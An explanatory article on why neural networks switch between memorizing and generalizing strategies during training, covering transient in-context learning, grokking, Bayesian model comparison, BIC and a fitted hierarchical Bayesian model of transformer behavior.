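# Bayesian trade-offs between accuracy and complexity as explanations of strategy switching in neural networks

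## What is a strategy switch, and what about it needs explaining?

A strategy switch is a change, during the training of a neural network, in the rule that best describes the network's behavior. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, called weights. Training changes the weights in many small steps to reduce the training loss, a measure of error on the training examples. In several well-studied cases, the network solves its task by one method, often quite well, and after much more training solves it by a different one, rather than steadily improving at a single method.

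A strategy, or predictor, is a rule for turning inputs into predictions. Different settings of the weights can implement the same strategy, and a network may follow a strategy only approximately. In one family of explanations for the switches, a network in training behaves as if it were choosing among strategies by weighing how well each one fits the data against how complex it is. The idea of such a trade-off is much older than the experiments. *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor* (MacKay, 2003) describes Occam's razor as the advice to take the simplest of several explanations that fit the observations, and Bayesian statistics makes that advice quantitative.

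### In-context linear regression

Much of the evidence comes from in-context learning in transformers, the type of network behind large language models. In-context learning is the ability to continue an unfamiliar task after seeing a few worked examples in the input, which language models can often do correctly although their weights do not change. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, studied this ability in a small setting where the best possible predictions have exact formulas.

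A task in their experiments is a vector w of d numbers, with d = 8 in most runs. An input x is a random vector of the same length, and its target is y = w·x + ε, where ε is random noise with variance σ² (0.25 in most runs). The transformer receives a sequence of up to 16 pairs (x, y), all from the same w, but never w itself. At each position it must predict the current y from the current x and the earlier pairs. Before training, the experimenters draw D tasks from a normal distribution, where D is the task diversity. Every training sequence uses one of these D tasks, picked at random, with fresh inputs and noise. A standard run has 500,000 steps with 256 sequences each, so the network processes 128 million different sequences but only D different tasks. Tests on new tasks from the normal distribution show whether the network has learned regression in general or the D tasks.

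The training loss here is the squared error, averaged over positions in the sequence. For a prediction f made from a context S (the earlier pairs and the current x), the expected squared error splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f-y)^2 \mid S\big] = \big(f-\mathbb{E}[y\mid S]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(y\mid S)$$

Only the left-hand term of the sum depends on f, and it is zero when f equals the average value of y given the context. That average depends on the set of possible tasks, and two different assumptions about this set give two predictors.

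Suppose that w could be any vector from the normal distribution. The best predictor is then ridge regression, which estimates the task as

$$\hat{w}_{\text{ridge}} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top Y$$

and predicts ŵ·x. The matrix X holds the earlier inputs as rows, Y holds their targets, and the term σ²I pulls the estimate toward zero, which matters most when the context contains few examples. Suppose instead that w must be one of the D training tasks w₁, …, w_D. The best predictor is then the discrete minimum mean squared error estimator, or dMMSE:

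$$\hat{w}_{\text{dMMSE}} = \sum_{i=1}^{D} p_i\, w_i, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{j}(y_j - w_i\cdot x_j)^2\Big)$$

This formula averages the stored tasks, weighting each by how well it fits the earlier pairs, with the weights scaled to sum to one. In this setting, ridge regression is the generalizing predictor and dMMSE is the memorizing predictor.

The two predictors can give very different estimates, as a one-dimensional example shows. Suppose the pool contains only the tasks w = 1 and w = −1, σ² is 0.25, and the context holds a single pair, x = 1 and y = 0.5. Ridge regression estimates w as 0.5/1.25 = 0.4. The memorizing predictor estimates 0.96, because a target of 0.5 is far more likely under w = 1 than under w = −1. The estimate of 0.96 is better for a sequence from the pool, but if the sequence comes from a new task with w = 0.5, ridge regression's estimate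 is much closer.

The split of the squared error also shows that dMMSE has a lower training loss than ridge regression. On sequences from the D training tasks, dMMSE is by construction the average of y given the context. The loss of ridge regression therefore exceeds that of dMMSE by the mean squared distance between their predictions, which is positive for every finite D. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* that the two predictions converge as D grows, so the loss gap becomes small, but at any finite D a network can still lower its loss by specializing. Training that fully minimized the loss would thus always end in dMMSE, which performs poorly on new tasks. For that reason, Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, call generalization in this setting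 "rather paradoxical".

### From a general solution to a memorized one

Transformers nevertheless reach ridge regression, and in many runs they then leave it. Raventós and colleagues measured the distance between a network's predictions and those of ridge regression on new tasks throughout training. When D was below a certain threshold, the distance fell at first, then rose again as the network approached dMMSE. This pattern is called transient generalization. *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (2026) later reported the same pattern in a three-block transformer with a small task pool, which first improved on held-out tasks and then overfitted to the training tasks. Removing memorized information from the trained network recovered roughly half of the lost performance, which suggests that the general solution had not entirely disappeared from the weights.

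The phenomenon got its name from a different task. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained transformers to label images of handwritten characters. Each input contained eight labeled images followed by one unlabeled image. Three of the eight belonged to the same class as the final image, and each class kept the same label throughout training. The network could therefore either copy the label of a matching image in the context, or ignore the context and use a link between image and label stored in its weights, which is called in-weights learning.

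Two tests distinguished these strategies. In one, the experimenters randomly assigned the labels 0 and 1 to the two classes in the context, so only copying could beat the chance level of 50%. In the other, the context contained no image of the right class, so copying was useless. Accuracy on the copying test rose and later fell, while accuracy on the stored-label test rose slowly and the training loss kept falling. Earlier experiments with identical settings stopped at 500,000 steps, before the peak, and showed no decline. Singh and colleagues ran most of their experiments for 50 million steps. They found the same rise and fall in networks of different depths, with more classes, and with inputs built from the word representations of the LLaMA language models.

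This case is stranger than the regression case because no formula guarantees the memorizing strategy a lower loss, since copying was sufficient for every training sequence and the network's accuracy on those sequences was 100%. The paper conjectures that a transformer's attention mechanism, which looks up matching items in the context, never matches perfectly and so leaves copying at a slight disadvantage. In a follow-up experiment in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), in-context learning persisted when the examples in the context matched the query example, which fits the conjecture.

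### From a memorized solution to a general one

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported a switch in the opposite direction in *Grokking*, nearly two years before Singh and colleagues described transience. They trained a small transformer on tables of arithmetic operations. In their best-known example, the operation is division modulo 97 (arithmetic on the numbers 0 to 96 that wraps around at 97), and the training set is a random half of the 9,312 possible equations. Each number appears as an arbitrary symbol, so the input doesn't reveal its size or order. The network answered the training equations almost perfectly after fewer than 1,000 steps. On the held-out equations, it showed very little sign of generalization until 100,000 steps, and its accuracy came close to perfect only near one million. The loss on these equations rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000, then began to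 fall again.

Power and colleagues gave the name grokking to this pattern, in which a network first memorizes a fixed training set and much later learns a rule that works on unseen examples. It is easy to reproduce. In *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a one-layer transformer learning multiplication modulo 113 from 30% of the table had memorized its training set by about the 500th pass through it, and the error on the remaining pairs fell sharply between passes 9,000 and 14,000. That network was trained with strong weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at every step, and many accounts of grokking give weight decay a central role. Power and colleagues found that weight decay more than halved the amount of data needed for generalization compared with most other interventions. But grokking does not require it, since they had switched it off in the division run just described.

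The pattern is less clear outside such small tasks. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining* (2025) reports that a large language model generalized late on particular groups of data, at different times for different groups, with no single switch for the whole model.

### Three puzzles

Why does a network learn a less accurate solution at all? In the regression setting, training pushes toward dMMSE from the first step, yet the network passes close to ridge regression on the way. Raventós and colleagues constructed a blurred dMMSE, with the amount of blur tuned for new tasks, and their transformers still did better than it on new tasks at intermediate task diversity. This is evidence against the explanation that the network lacks the capacity to store D tasks exactly and settles for a blurred version of them. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) adds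 that a network could fit the training data imperfectly in countless ways, so it is curious that it learns the one that captures the process from which the tasks came.

We need to explain why the network later drops a solution that works. The loss gap explains where training should end, but it was there all along, so it does not explain the delay. Carroll and colleagues observe that the usual explanations are each incomplete. A bias toward simple solutions can explain why the network first learns ridge regression, but not why it later abandons it. A drive toward lower loss explains only the second.

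The last thing to explain is why the direction of the switch differs between the two cases. Singh and colleagues describe transience as, in a sense, the opposite of grokking. The idea that networks learn simple rules first fits the regression experiments but seems to fail for modular division, where the table of answers comes first. The idea that long training favors memorization also fails for modular division. The direction can also change within a single task. When Singh and colleagues penalized large weights in their character experiments, in-context learning no longer faded within the length of their runs, and in-weights learning declined somewhat instead.

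In the regression experiments every sequence is new, so longer training also means more evidence about the task pool. In the grokking experiments the network trains repeatedly on the same few thousand equations, so the evidence stays constant as training time grows. The word "memorizing" also means memorizing a list of tasks in the regression experiments, but a list of answers in the grokking experiments.

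### Likelihood, odds and code length

The accounts that try to solve these puzzles share a small set of tools, the most basic of which is the log loss. If a strategy assigns probability p to the outcome that actually occurs, its log loss on that example is −log p. The loss is zero when p is 1 and large when p is close to 0. Probabilities multiply across examples, so their logarithms add, and the total log loss over a data set is minus the logarithm of the likelihood, which is the probability that the strategy gave to the whole data set. Squared error can also be treated as a log loss. If a prediction f is the mean of a normal distribution with fixed variance σ², the log loss on an observed value y is (y − f)²/(2σ²) plus a constant.

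Bayes' rule compares two strategies, A and B, in the light of the data:

$$\frac{P(A\mid \text{data})}{P(B\mid \text{data})} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(\text{data}\mid A)}{P(\text{data}\mid B)}$$

The left-hand side is the posterior odds, how much more probable A is than B after taking the data into account. The right-hand side contains the prior odds, how plausible each strategy was before any data, and the likelihood ratio, also called the Bayes factor. Suppose A gave probability 0.8 to each of ten observed outcomes and B gave each of them 0.5. The likelihood ratio is then 1.6¹⁰, or about 110 to 1 in favor of A. If A is a complicated strategy and the prior odds were 1,000 to 1 against it, the posterior odds still favor B by about 9 to 1.

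The same calculation can be done in bits. Arithmetic coding uses a predictor's probabilities to compress data. According to *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026), a sequence to which the predictor assigns probability p takes at most −log₂ p + 2 bits. No code can do better on average than the entropy of the data, which log loss equals when the predictor's probabilities are exactly right. Lowering the log loss is therefore equivalent to compressing the data better, as the title of *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) claims. Conversely, a description of length ℓ bits corresponds to a probability of 2^−ℓ, so a prior that favors simple strategies also specifies how many bits it takes to describe each strategy.

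Ignoring the small overhead of the code, strategy A in the example encodes the ten outcomes in 3.2 bits and B needs 10, so A saves 6.8 bits on the data. But prior odds of 1,000 to 1 against A mean that A takes about 10 bits more to describe. B's total is therefore 3.2 bits shorter, which matches the odds of 9 to 1 in favor of B calculated earlier, since 2 to the power 3.2 is about 9.

### What "selecting a strategy" means

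None of this requires a network to hold two candidate strategies and compare them. Wurgaft and colleagues borrow rational analysis from cognitive science, where it explains a learner's behavior as the best adaptation to its data under its limitations, without a claim that the learner carries out the calculation. The strategies are descriptions of behavior that an experimenter identifies from outside the network. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026), for example, the networks learned to continue sequences from a fixed set of random processes, and their training loss flattened out at levels close to the losses of predictors that the researchers had derived mathematically.

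Much simpler methods that do not deliberate show the same behavior. Miller, O'Neill and Bui found grokking in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a standard statistical method for fitting curves, in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023). They suggest that grokking may occur wherever both error and complexity guide the search for a solution. Turnbull and Simon applied kernel regression, which fits a weighted sum of features fixed in advance, to the in-context regression task. As the amount of data grew, its predictions first came close to those of ridge regression, and their theory predicts that they eventually match those of dMMSE.

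## Why should a more complex solution win as data accumulates?

Bayes' rule favors a more complex strategy once there is enough data, because the benefit of a better fit grows with every example while the penalty for complexity grows slowly or not at all. The logarithm of the posterior odds shows the two parts separately. For n independent examples,

$$\log\frac{P(\text{complex}\mid \text{data})}{P(\text{simple}\mid \text{data})} \approx n\,\Delta L - \text{penalty}(n)$$

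The loss gap ΔL is the simple strategy's average log loss minus the complex strategy's. Log losses add across examples, so the total difference after n examples is about nΔL. The log odds are positive when the complex strategy is more probable. Logarithms are natural, so the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

The main accounts of strategy switching penalize complexity differently. Wurgaft and colleagues use a simplicity prior, which sets the odds against the complex strategy before any data arrive, so their penalty is constant. Carroll and colleagues take their penalty from singular learning theory, and it grows in proportion to log n, where n is the number of data points. Under either penalty, the complex strategy eventually wins if its loss is lower, because its total advantage in loss grows in proportion to n. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) notes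 that, for the logarithmic penalty, n/log n keeps increasing.

### A worked example

Suppose the complex strategy's loss is lower by only 0.01 nats per sequence. In the regression experiments of Raventós and colleagues, that would correspond to a gap of about 0.0003 in mean squared error.

Suppose also that the penalty is fixed at 500 nats. After 10,000 sequences, the complex strategy has gained 100 nats from its better fit, which is 400 less than the penalty. The gain equals the penalty when 0.01n = 500, at n = 50,000. If the penalty is 20 log n instead, the two are equal when 0.01n = 20 log n. Solving this numerically gives n of about 19,800, where the gain and the penalty are both about 198 nats.

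| Loss gap (nats per sequence) | Switch with a fixed penalty of 500 | Switch with a penalty of 20 log n |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50,000 | about 19,800 |
| 0.005 | 100,000 | about 42,600 |
| 0.0001 | 5,000,000 | about 2,980,000 |

If the penalty is fixed, halving the loss gap exactly doubles the waiting time. If the penalty grows logarithmically, the waiting time slightly more than doubles, because the penalty rises from 198 to 213 nats during the longer wait.

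The switch is abrupt compared with the wait before it. With the fixed penalty and the larger gap, the odds go from 100 to 1 against the complex strategy to 100 to 1 in its favor within about 920 sequences. Chance can shift the timing of the switch by more than that. If the complex strategy is exactly right and the noise is normal, the total gain after 50,000 sequences has a standard deviation of at least 30 nats, so in any one data set the switch could easily come 3,000 sequences early or late.

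### Where the penalty comes from

A simplicity prior penalizes complexity by decree. But a complex model with adjustable parameters pays a penalty even if it starts with the same prior probability as its rival. MacKay, in *Bayesian Interpolation* (1992), explains why by separating the probability of the data under a model into two factors:

$$P(\text{data}\mid \text{model}) \approx P(\text{data}\mid \hat{w}) \times \frac{\Delta w}{\Delta_0 w}$$

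The first factor is the likelihood at the best-fitting parameter value ŵ. The second is the Occam factor, which is the width of the range of values that remain plausible after seeing the data, divided by the width of the range that seemed possible before. The Occam factor is small if the model had to be tuned precisely to fit the data.

A coin provides a one-parameter example. In the simple model, the coin is fair. In the complex model, the coin's bias toward heads can be any value from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely in advance. If 100 tosses give 60 heads, a bias of 0.6 makes this sequence 7.5 times as probable as a fair coin does. But the complex model's prior probability is spread over the whole range, and only a stretch about 0.12 wide fits the data well. Multiplying 7.5 by 0.12 gives roughly 0.9, so the data support the two models almost equally.

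Now suppose that 400 tosses give 240 heads, the same proportion. The likelihood ratio rises to the fourth power of its old value, about 3,150, but the plausible range only halves, to about 0.06. The odds are therefore about 190 to 1 in favor of the complex model.

MacKay interprets the Occam factor by treating the complex model as a set of equivalent submodels, only one of which remains plausible after the data are seen. The factor is one divided by the number of submodels. For the coin, the submodels are the distinguishable values of the bias, of which there are about eight after 100 tosses and sixteen after 400.

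The plausible range narrows in proportion to 1/√n, so minus the logarithm of the Occam factor grows like ½ log n. With d parameters the factors multiply and the penalties add up to (d/2) log n. In the words of Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, "Every parameter costs half a log n." The general result is older. Schwarz (1978), in *Estimating the Dimension of a Model*, showed that

$$\log P(\text{data}\mid \text{model}) = \log P(\text{data}\mid \hat{w}) - \frac{d}{2}\log n + R$$

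where the remainder R stays bounded as n grows. Dropping R leaves the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, which statisticians use to choose between models with different numbers of parameters. The penalty of 20 log n in the worked example is what BIC would charge for 40 extra parameters.

Schwarz's proof covers independent observations from a standard family of distributions and competing models that are linear subspaces of the parameter space. Almost any prior works if it does not rule out part of a model, because the prior affects only R. *Bayes factor consistency* (2016) likewise finds that the prior's effect on the Bayes factor stays of order one as n grows.

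R can be large even though it is bounded. It includes any simplicity prior, even one that puts a strategy 500 nats behind, and BIC ignores it. MacKay distinguishes the Occam factor from a prior bias against complex models, such as the one Patrick and Wallace based on the length of computer programs when they compared theories about the geometry of ancient stone circles. He argues that with enough data the Occam factor always matters more. In the worked example, though, 20 log n exceeds 500 only when n passes 72 billion. A strategy with both penalties would take over at about 72,400 sequences, and most of that wait would be due to the prior.

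BIC cannot directly compare two strategies within one network, since both use the same number of weights, d. Singular learning theory replaces BIC's d/2 with the local learning coefficient λ, which can differ between regions of the same parameter space.

### Two measured crossings

Chen, Lau and colleagues tested the formula on a very small network in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023). The network compresses six inputs into two dimensions and then reconstructs them. In one solution the weights form a pentagon that represents five of the inputs, and in another they form a hexagon that represents all six. The pentagon has a loss of 0.06874 and a λ of 7. The hexagon has a lower loss, 0.04819, and a higher λ, 8.5. Its weights are also larger, which costs it another 2.75 nats under the normal prior used in the experiment. The crossing condition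 is therefore

$$0.02055\,n = 1.5\log n + 2.75$$

which gives n = 601. The experimenters then drew samples from the actual posterior at different values of n, and the majority changed from pentagons to hexagons between 600 and 700 examples.

This is good evidence that the formula can work at modest sample sizes, but the close agreement depends on the constant, without which the formula gives about 445. Chen and colleagues also warn against reading much into the comparison below 400 examples, where the samples become harder to classify. They found the switch in the posterior, and did not see ordinary gradient training go from the pentagon to the hexagon.

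van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij (2008), in *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner*, found a second crossing when they predicted Oscar Wilde's *The Picture of Dorian Gray* one character at a time. Their simple model used only the previous character. Their complex model used the previous two, so it had many more probabilities to learn. For roughly the first 100,000 characters, the simple model predicted better and built up a lead of about 40,000 bits. The complex model predicted better after that, but its total did not catch up until about character 310,000. Between those two points, a standard Bayesian mixture of the models still gave most of its weight to the simple model, even though the complex model was now predicting better.

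The complex model's only disadvantage was the bad predictions it made while learning its parameters, since the experiment imposed no separate penalty on it. These early losses are the Occam factor in another form. The posterior includes them in full, so it starts to favor the complex model long after that model has become the better one to use.

Van Erven and colleagues showed that this delay is avoidable. Their switch distribution assigns prior probability to sequences of models instead of assuming that one model is best throughout. It began to follow the complex model almost as soon as that model predicted better. The timing of a switch therefore depends on a learner's assumptions about whether the best model changes, as well as on loss and complexity.

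### When a switch occurs

The formula predicts a switch from the simple strategy to the complex one only if the complex strategy is more accurate and its complexity penalty grows more slowly than its gain from accuracy as data accumulates.

| Case | Log odds of the complex strategy as n grows | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The complex strategy is more accurate | Negative at first, then rising in proportion to n | The simple strategy leads, then gives way |
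| Both are equally accurate | Constant with a fixed penalty, falling with a logarithmic one | The simple strategy wins for good |
| The simple strategy is also more accurate | Falling in proportion to n | The simple strategy leads from the start, with no transient phase |
| The complex strategy is more accurate, but each example adds at least as much to its penalty as to its gain | Never positive | The simple strategy wins for good |

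Carroll and colleagues expect the third case when the task diversity D in in-context regression is very small. Memorizing a few tasks is then simpler than implementing ridge regression and also fits better, so training should go straight to the memorizing predictor, dMMSE.

The simple strategy gains ground slowly when both strategies are equally accurate, while the complex one gains much faster when it is more accurate. If exactly half of the coin tosses are heads, the odds in favor of the fair-coin model are 8 to 1 after 100 tosses and only 16 to 1 after 400. *Bayesian sample size determination for multi-site replication studies* (2023) reports that, for a simple model contained in a larger one, the Bayes factor grows like the square root of n if the simple model is true, but exponentially if it is false and the larger model is true. *Occam Factor for Gaussian Models With Unknown Variance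 Structure* (2021) gives the corresponding rates for the logarithm of the Bayes factor, which are proportional to log n and to n.

Extra parameters always fit some of the noise, so the complex model's best fit looks a little better even when the simple model is true. Course notes from MIT, *The Bayes Information Criterion (BIC)* (2015), show why BIC still favors the simple model when n is large. The distribution of the spurious improvement converges as n grows, while the BIC penalty increases without limit. The older Akaike information criterion (AIC) has a fixed penalty per parameter, which does not outgrow the improvement in this way. According to *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019), BIC selects the smallest model containing the truth for all large n, whereas AIC keeps some probability of choosing a model that is too large.

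A posterior can also move from a complex strategy to a simple one if both fit equally well and the simple one starts at a disadvantage. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) calls this drop in complexity at equal loss a "Type-B" transition, and calls a change to higher complexity and lower loss "Type-A". Suppose the simple strategy's λ is lower by 5, but its log prior is 50 nats lower. It overtakes the complex strategy when 5 log n = 50, at about 22,000 examples. Grokking also moves from a complex strategy to a simpler one, but a growing n cannot drive it because the training set is fixed.

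### If the memorizer grows with the data

The complexity of dMMSE depends on D and stays the same however many sequences the network sees, whereas a table of answers to the training examples gets longer with each new example.

Suppose the complex strategy starts 500 nats behind and each new sequence adds 0.002 nats to its penalty. With a loss gap of 0.01 nats per sequence, its net gain is 0.008 nats per sequence, and the switch moves from 50,000 to 62,500 sequences. If each sequence adds 0.01 nats or more to the penalty, the complex strategy never catches up. A penalty that grows more slowly than the number of sequences, n, only delays the switch. For example, a penalty of 5√n puts the switch at 250,000 sequences.

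The "Sure Thing" hypothesis, an extreme case that MacKay credits to the physicist E. T. Jaynes, predicts exactly the data that occurred. For 100 coin tosses, it assigns the observed sequence a probability of 1, while the fair-coin model assigns it 2⁻¹⁰⁰. But there is one such hypothesis for each of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, and they must share the prior probability given to the class. Even if the class received all of the prior probability, an equal split would give each hypothesis 2⁻¹⁰⁰, which would cancel its advantage in fit. More tosses don't change this, since each one doubles both the likelihood advantage and the number of hypotheses sharing the prior.

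### What the argument assumes

The crossing argument compares a fixed set of candidate strategies. If a third strategy has intermediate loss and complexity, the posterior may move to it first, and the crossing point calculated for the original two may be irrelevant. Neither of the two has to match the process that generated the data, because their losses enter the formula only through their difference, but the network must be able to implement both.

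The loss gap must also persist, as it does between ridge regression and dMMSE for any fixed pool of tasks. If the gap shrank in proportion to 1/n as data accumulated, n times the gap would stay constant and might never exceed the penalty.

Finally, the argument assumes that every example counts fully as evidence. Wurgaft and colleagues relax this assumption by letting evidence grow like n raised to a power less than one, which delays a switch but doesn't prevent it. Repeated passes over a fixed training set add no evidence, so they leave the posterior odds unchanged.

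If the assumptions hold, a persistent loss gap eventually outweighs a fixed complexity penalty, however small the gap and however large the penalty. Over the 128 million sequences of a standard regression run, a gap of four millionths of a nat per sequence would be enough to overcome a penalty of 500 nats. Complexity can therefore only delay the switch, though the delay may matter a great deal in practice. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry about this delay because, with limited data, learning could settle on a simplified version of what the trainers intended.

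For in-context regression, the argument implies that ridge regression should "always eventually" give way to dMMSE, as Carroll and colleagues put it. But their transformers trained on 362 or more tasks approached ridge regression and were still close to it when training ended. Either the runs were too short or at least one of the assumptions fails for real networks.

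## How does the hierarchical Bayesian model predict a transformer's behavior?

The crossing argument gives the odds between two strategies after n examples. Wurgaft and colleagues turn those odds into a prediction of what a transformer outputs at any point in its training. They assume that the output is an average of the memorizing and generalizing predictors' outputs, and that each predictor's weight in the average is its posterior probability:

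$$h(s) = \operatorname{\sigma}(\eta)\,M(s) + \big(1-\operatorname{\sigma}(\eta)\big)\,G(s)$$

Here s is the input sequence, M(s) and G(s) are the outputs of the memorizing and generalizing predictors, and η is the log posterior odds in favor of the memorizing predictor. The sigmoid function σ(η) = 1/(1 + e^−η), unrelated to the noise variance σ², converts log odds into a probability. It equals 0.5 when η is 0 and about 0.95 when η is 3. The model is hierarchical because it applies Bayes' rule at two levels. At the inner level, M and G are Bayesian averages over tasks, based on the examples in the context. The outer level averages M and G, using the training data to weigh one against the other.

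The log odds depend on the length of training and on the task diversity D:

$$\eta(n,D) = \gamma\, n^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D) - \Delta K(D)^{\beta}$$

As D grows, the loss gap ΔL shrinks and the penalty rises, because the memorizing predictor has to store every task. The last term stands for ln 2 · (K_M^β − K_G^β), where K_M and K_G are the complexities of the two predictors in bits. Wurgaft and colleagues fit the constants α, β and γ to the network's behavior. Their n is the number of training steps. Every step uses the same number of new sequences, so counting sequences instead would only change γ.

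To illustrate the formula with invented values, suppose α is 0.5, γ is 1, the loss gap is 0.03 nats and the penalty is 5.3 nats. Then η = 0.03√n − 5.3, and the weight on the memorizing predictor is 9% after 10,000 steps, 50% after about 31,200 and 98.5% after 100,000. In the earlier one-dimensional example, where ridge regression predicted 0.4 and the memorizing predictor 0.96, a network that followed the formula would predict 0.45, 0.68 and 0.95 at those three points.

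### From Bayes' rule to the formula

Many settings of the weights implement the same predictor Q, and the posterior probability of Q is the sum of the posterior probabilities of all those settings. They make identical predictions, so they share one likelihood, which can be taken outside the sum. What remains inside is their total prior probability, which represents how strongly the architecture and the training method favor Q before any data arrive. Up to a constant that is the same for both predictors,

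$$\log P(Q\mid \text{data}) = -\,n_{\text{eff}}\,L_Q + \log P(Q)$$

where L_Q is the average loss of Q on the training distribution and n_eff is the number of examples that count as evidence.

For an ideal Bayesian learner, n_eff is simply n. Wurgaft and colleagues assume that a transformer gets less out of its examples, and they estimate how much less from scaling laws, the empirical finding that a network's loss falls roughly as a power of the amount of training data:

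$$L(n) \approx L(\infty) + \frac{A}{n^{\alpha}}$$

The second term is the excess loss, the part that more training would remove. They add up the excess loss over all training steps and divide by L_Q, which they treat as the loss that a Bayesian learner removes in a single update:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{L_Q}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{A}{k^{\alpha}} \approx \frac{A}{(1-\alpha)\,L_Q}\,n^{1-\alpha} = \gamma\, n^{1-\alpha}$$

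The approximation holds for α between 0 and 1, and γ combines the constants. Later examples therefore add less evidence than earlier ones. If α is 0.5, the second half of a training run supplies 29% of the evidence.

The prior comes from algorithmic information theory. The Kolmogorov complexity K(Q) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes Q, and the theory's universal prior gives Q a probability proportional to 2^−K(Q). A short program may still be awkward for a transformer to implement, so Wurgaft and colleagues raise K to a power:

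$$P(Q) \propto 2^{-K(Q)^{\beta}}$$

Subtracting the log posterior of G from that of M then gives the formula for η. The prior follows from the theory only when β = 1.

### Complexity from file compressors

No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly, but the size of any compressed file from which the predictor can be recovered is an upper limit on it. For each predictor, Wurgaft and colleagues bundled the Python source code, without comments or unnecessary spaces, with the arrays of numbers that the predictor needs. For the memorizing predictor, these include the table of training tasks. They stored each array as the differences between successive numbers to expose any structure. They then compressed the bundle with four standard compressors (lzma, bzip2, brotli and zstd) and used the smallest compressed size as K.

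Suppose each predictor's code compresses to 4,000 bits. The memorizing predictor also needs a table of 64 tasks, each with eight 32-bit numbers, which adds 16,384 bits because random numbers hardly compress. The penalty would be about 11,400 nats with β = 1, 55 nats with β = 0.5, and 5.3 nats, the value in the earlier example, with β = 0.3.

The penalty has to be this small because many of the transformers change gradually. An average of two predictors looks like a mixture only while η is within a few nats of zero. If the penalty were 11,400 nats, η would cross that range in a tiny fraction of the run, and the network would seem to jump from one predictor to the other. A large part of β's effect is therefore to reduce thousands of bits of program length to a few nats.

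Unless β = 1, the power also makes the penalty depend on code that both predictors share. Wurgaft and colleagues leave the PyTorch library out of the bundles because both predictors use it, and they argue that including it would not change the relative complexities. But a shared constant cancels in the subtraction only when β = 1. In the example with β = 0.3, another 10,000 bits of shared code would cut the penalty from 5.3 nats to 3.2. The absolute size of the programs therefore matters, but it depends on which operations are treated as free. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that some of these operations may be easier for a transformer than others, and whether compressed code is the right measure at all remains in dispute.

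### Three kinds of task

The experiments cover three settings, each with its own pair of predictors.

| Setting | One task | Memorizing predictor | Generalizing predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balls and urns | An urn with fixed proportions of several types of ball | Averages the stored urns, weighted by how well each fits the draws so far | Counts the draws so far, after adding one to the count of every type |
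| Linear regression | A vector w | dMMSE | Ridge regression |
| Classification | An item with a label of 0 or 1 | Compares the query with stored items and ignores the context | Copies the labels of similar items in the context |

In the urn setting, each sequence consists of draws from one urn, with replacement, and the network predicts the next ball. The classification setting resembles the character experiments of Singh and colleagues but is simpler. Each sequence contains many labeled items, all slightly distorted by noise, and ends with another noisy version of one of them, whose label the network must predict. One sequence therefore draws on many tasks, unlike a regression sequence, which uses only one.

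Wurgaft and colleagues trained small transformers at 11 values of D, from 4 to 4,096, for 100,000 steps each. Together, the 11 runs form a map of the network's behavior at every combination of training time and task diversity. They produced 72 such maps, varying the context length, task dimension and network width.

To place a network h between the two predictors, they used a measure called relative distance:

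$$d_{\text{rel}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{d(h,G)-d(h,M)}{d(G,M)}\right)$$

The function d measures how far apart two sets of predictions are. The relative distance is 0 if the network matches the generalizing predictor, G, and 1 if it matches the memorizing predictor, M. If the network is 0.3 from G and 0.1 from M, and G and M are 0.4 apart, the relative distance is 0.75.

All three settings showed the same pattern. With few tasks, the networks behaved like the memorizing predictor from early on, and with many tasks they stayed close to the generalizing one. With an intermediate number of tasks, they showed transient generalization.

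The measure assumes that the network lies on a straight line between the two predictors. When it doesn't, the value can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, and Wurgaft and colleagues set it to the nearest limit. The relative distance can also rise while a network is moving closer to the generalizing predictor. In regression runs with 256 and 512 tasks, the networks moved closer to both predictors but approached the memorizing one faster.

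### How well three parameters fit

For each map, Wurgaft and colleagues chose the values of α, β and γ that brought the formula's outputs closest to the transformer's. They fit these values on 80% of the combinations of training time and task diversity and tested them on the other 20%. The formula matched the transformer well on both parts. Across all maps, the mean R² (where 1 is a perfect fit) was 0.97 for linear regression, the mean agreement was 0.92 for classification, and the mean rank correlation was 0.97 for balls and urns.

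These scores partly reflect how similar the two predictors are. When D is large, M and G give almost the same outputs, so nearly any weighting of them would match a network that resembles both. Comparing the weights themselves is more informative. The predicted weight on the memorizing predictor correlated with the relative distance at 0.99 for regression and urns and 0.98 for classification, although the fit never used the relative distance directly. Both quantities come from the same network outputs, so this check is stricter but does not independently confirm the model.

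The held-out conditions came from the same maps as the fitted ones, so success on them shows that the formula can interpolate between observed conditions. That is easier than predicting much longer runs or larger task pools. Predicting when the switch happens is a harder test.

Wurgaft and colleagues also removed the parameters one at a time. Without β, the formula penalized complexity far more heavily than the transformers did. Without α, it predicted that they would memorize much too quickly. The fit also became worse without γ. These ablations are good evidence against the simplest Bayesian account, in which every example counts fully and each bit of program length lowers the log prior by one bit. They do not show that only this formula fits, because they compare it with reduced versions of itself and not with rivals such as one whose penalty grows with log n.

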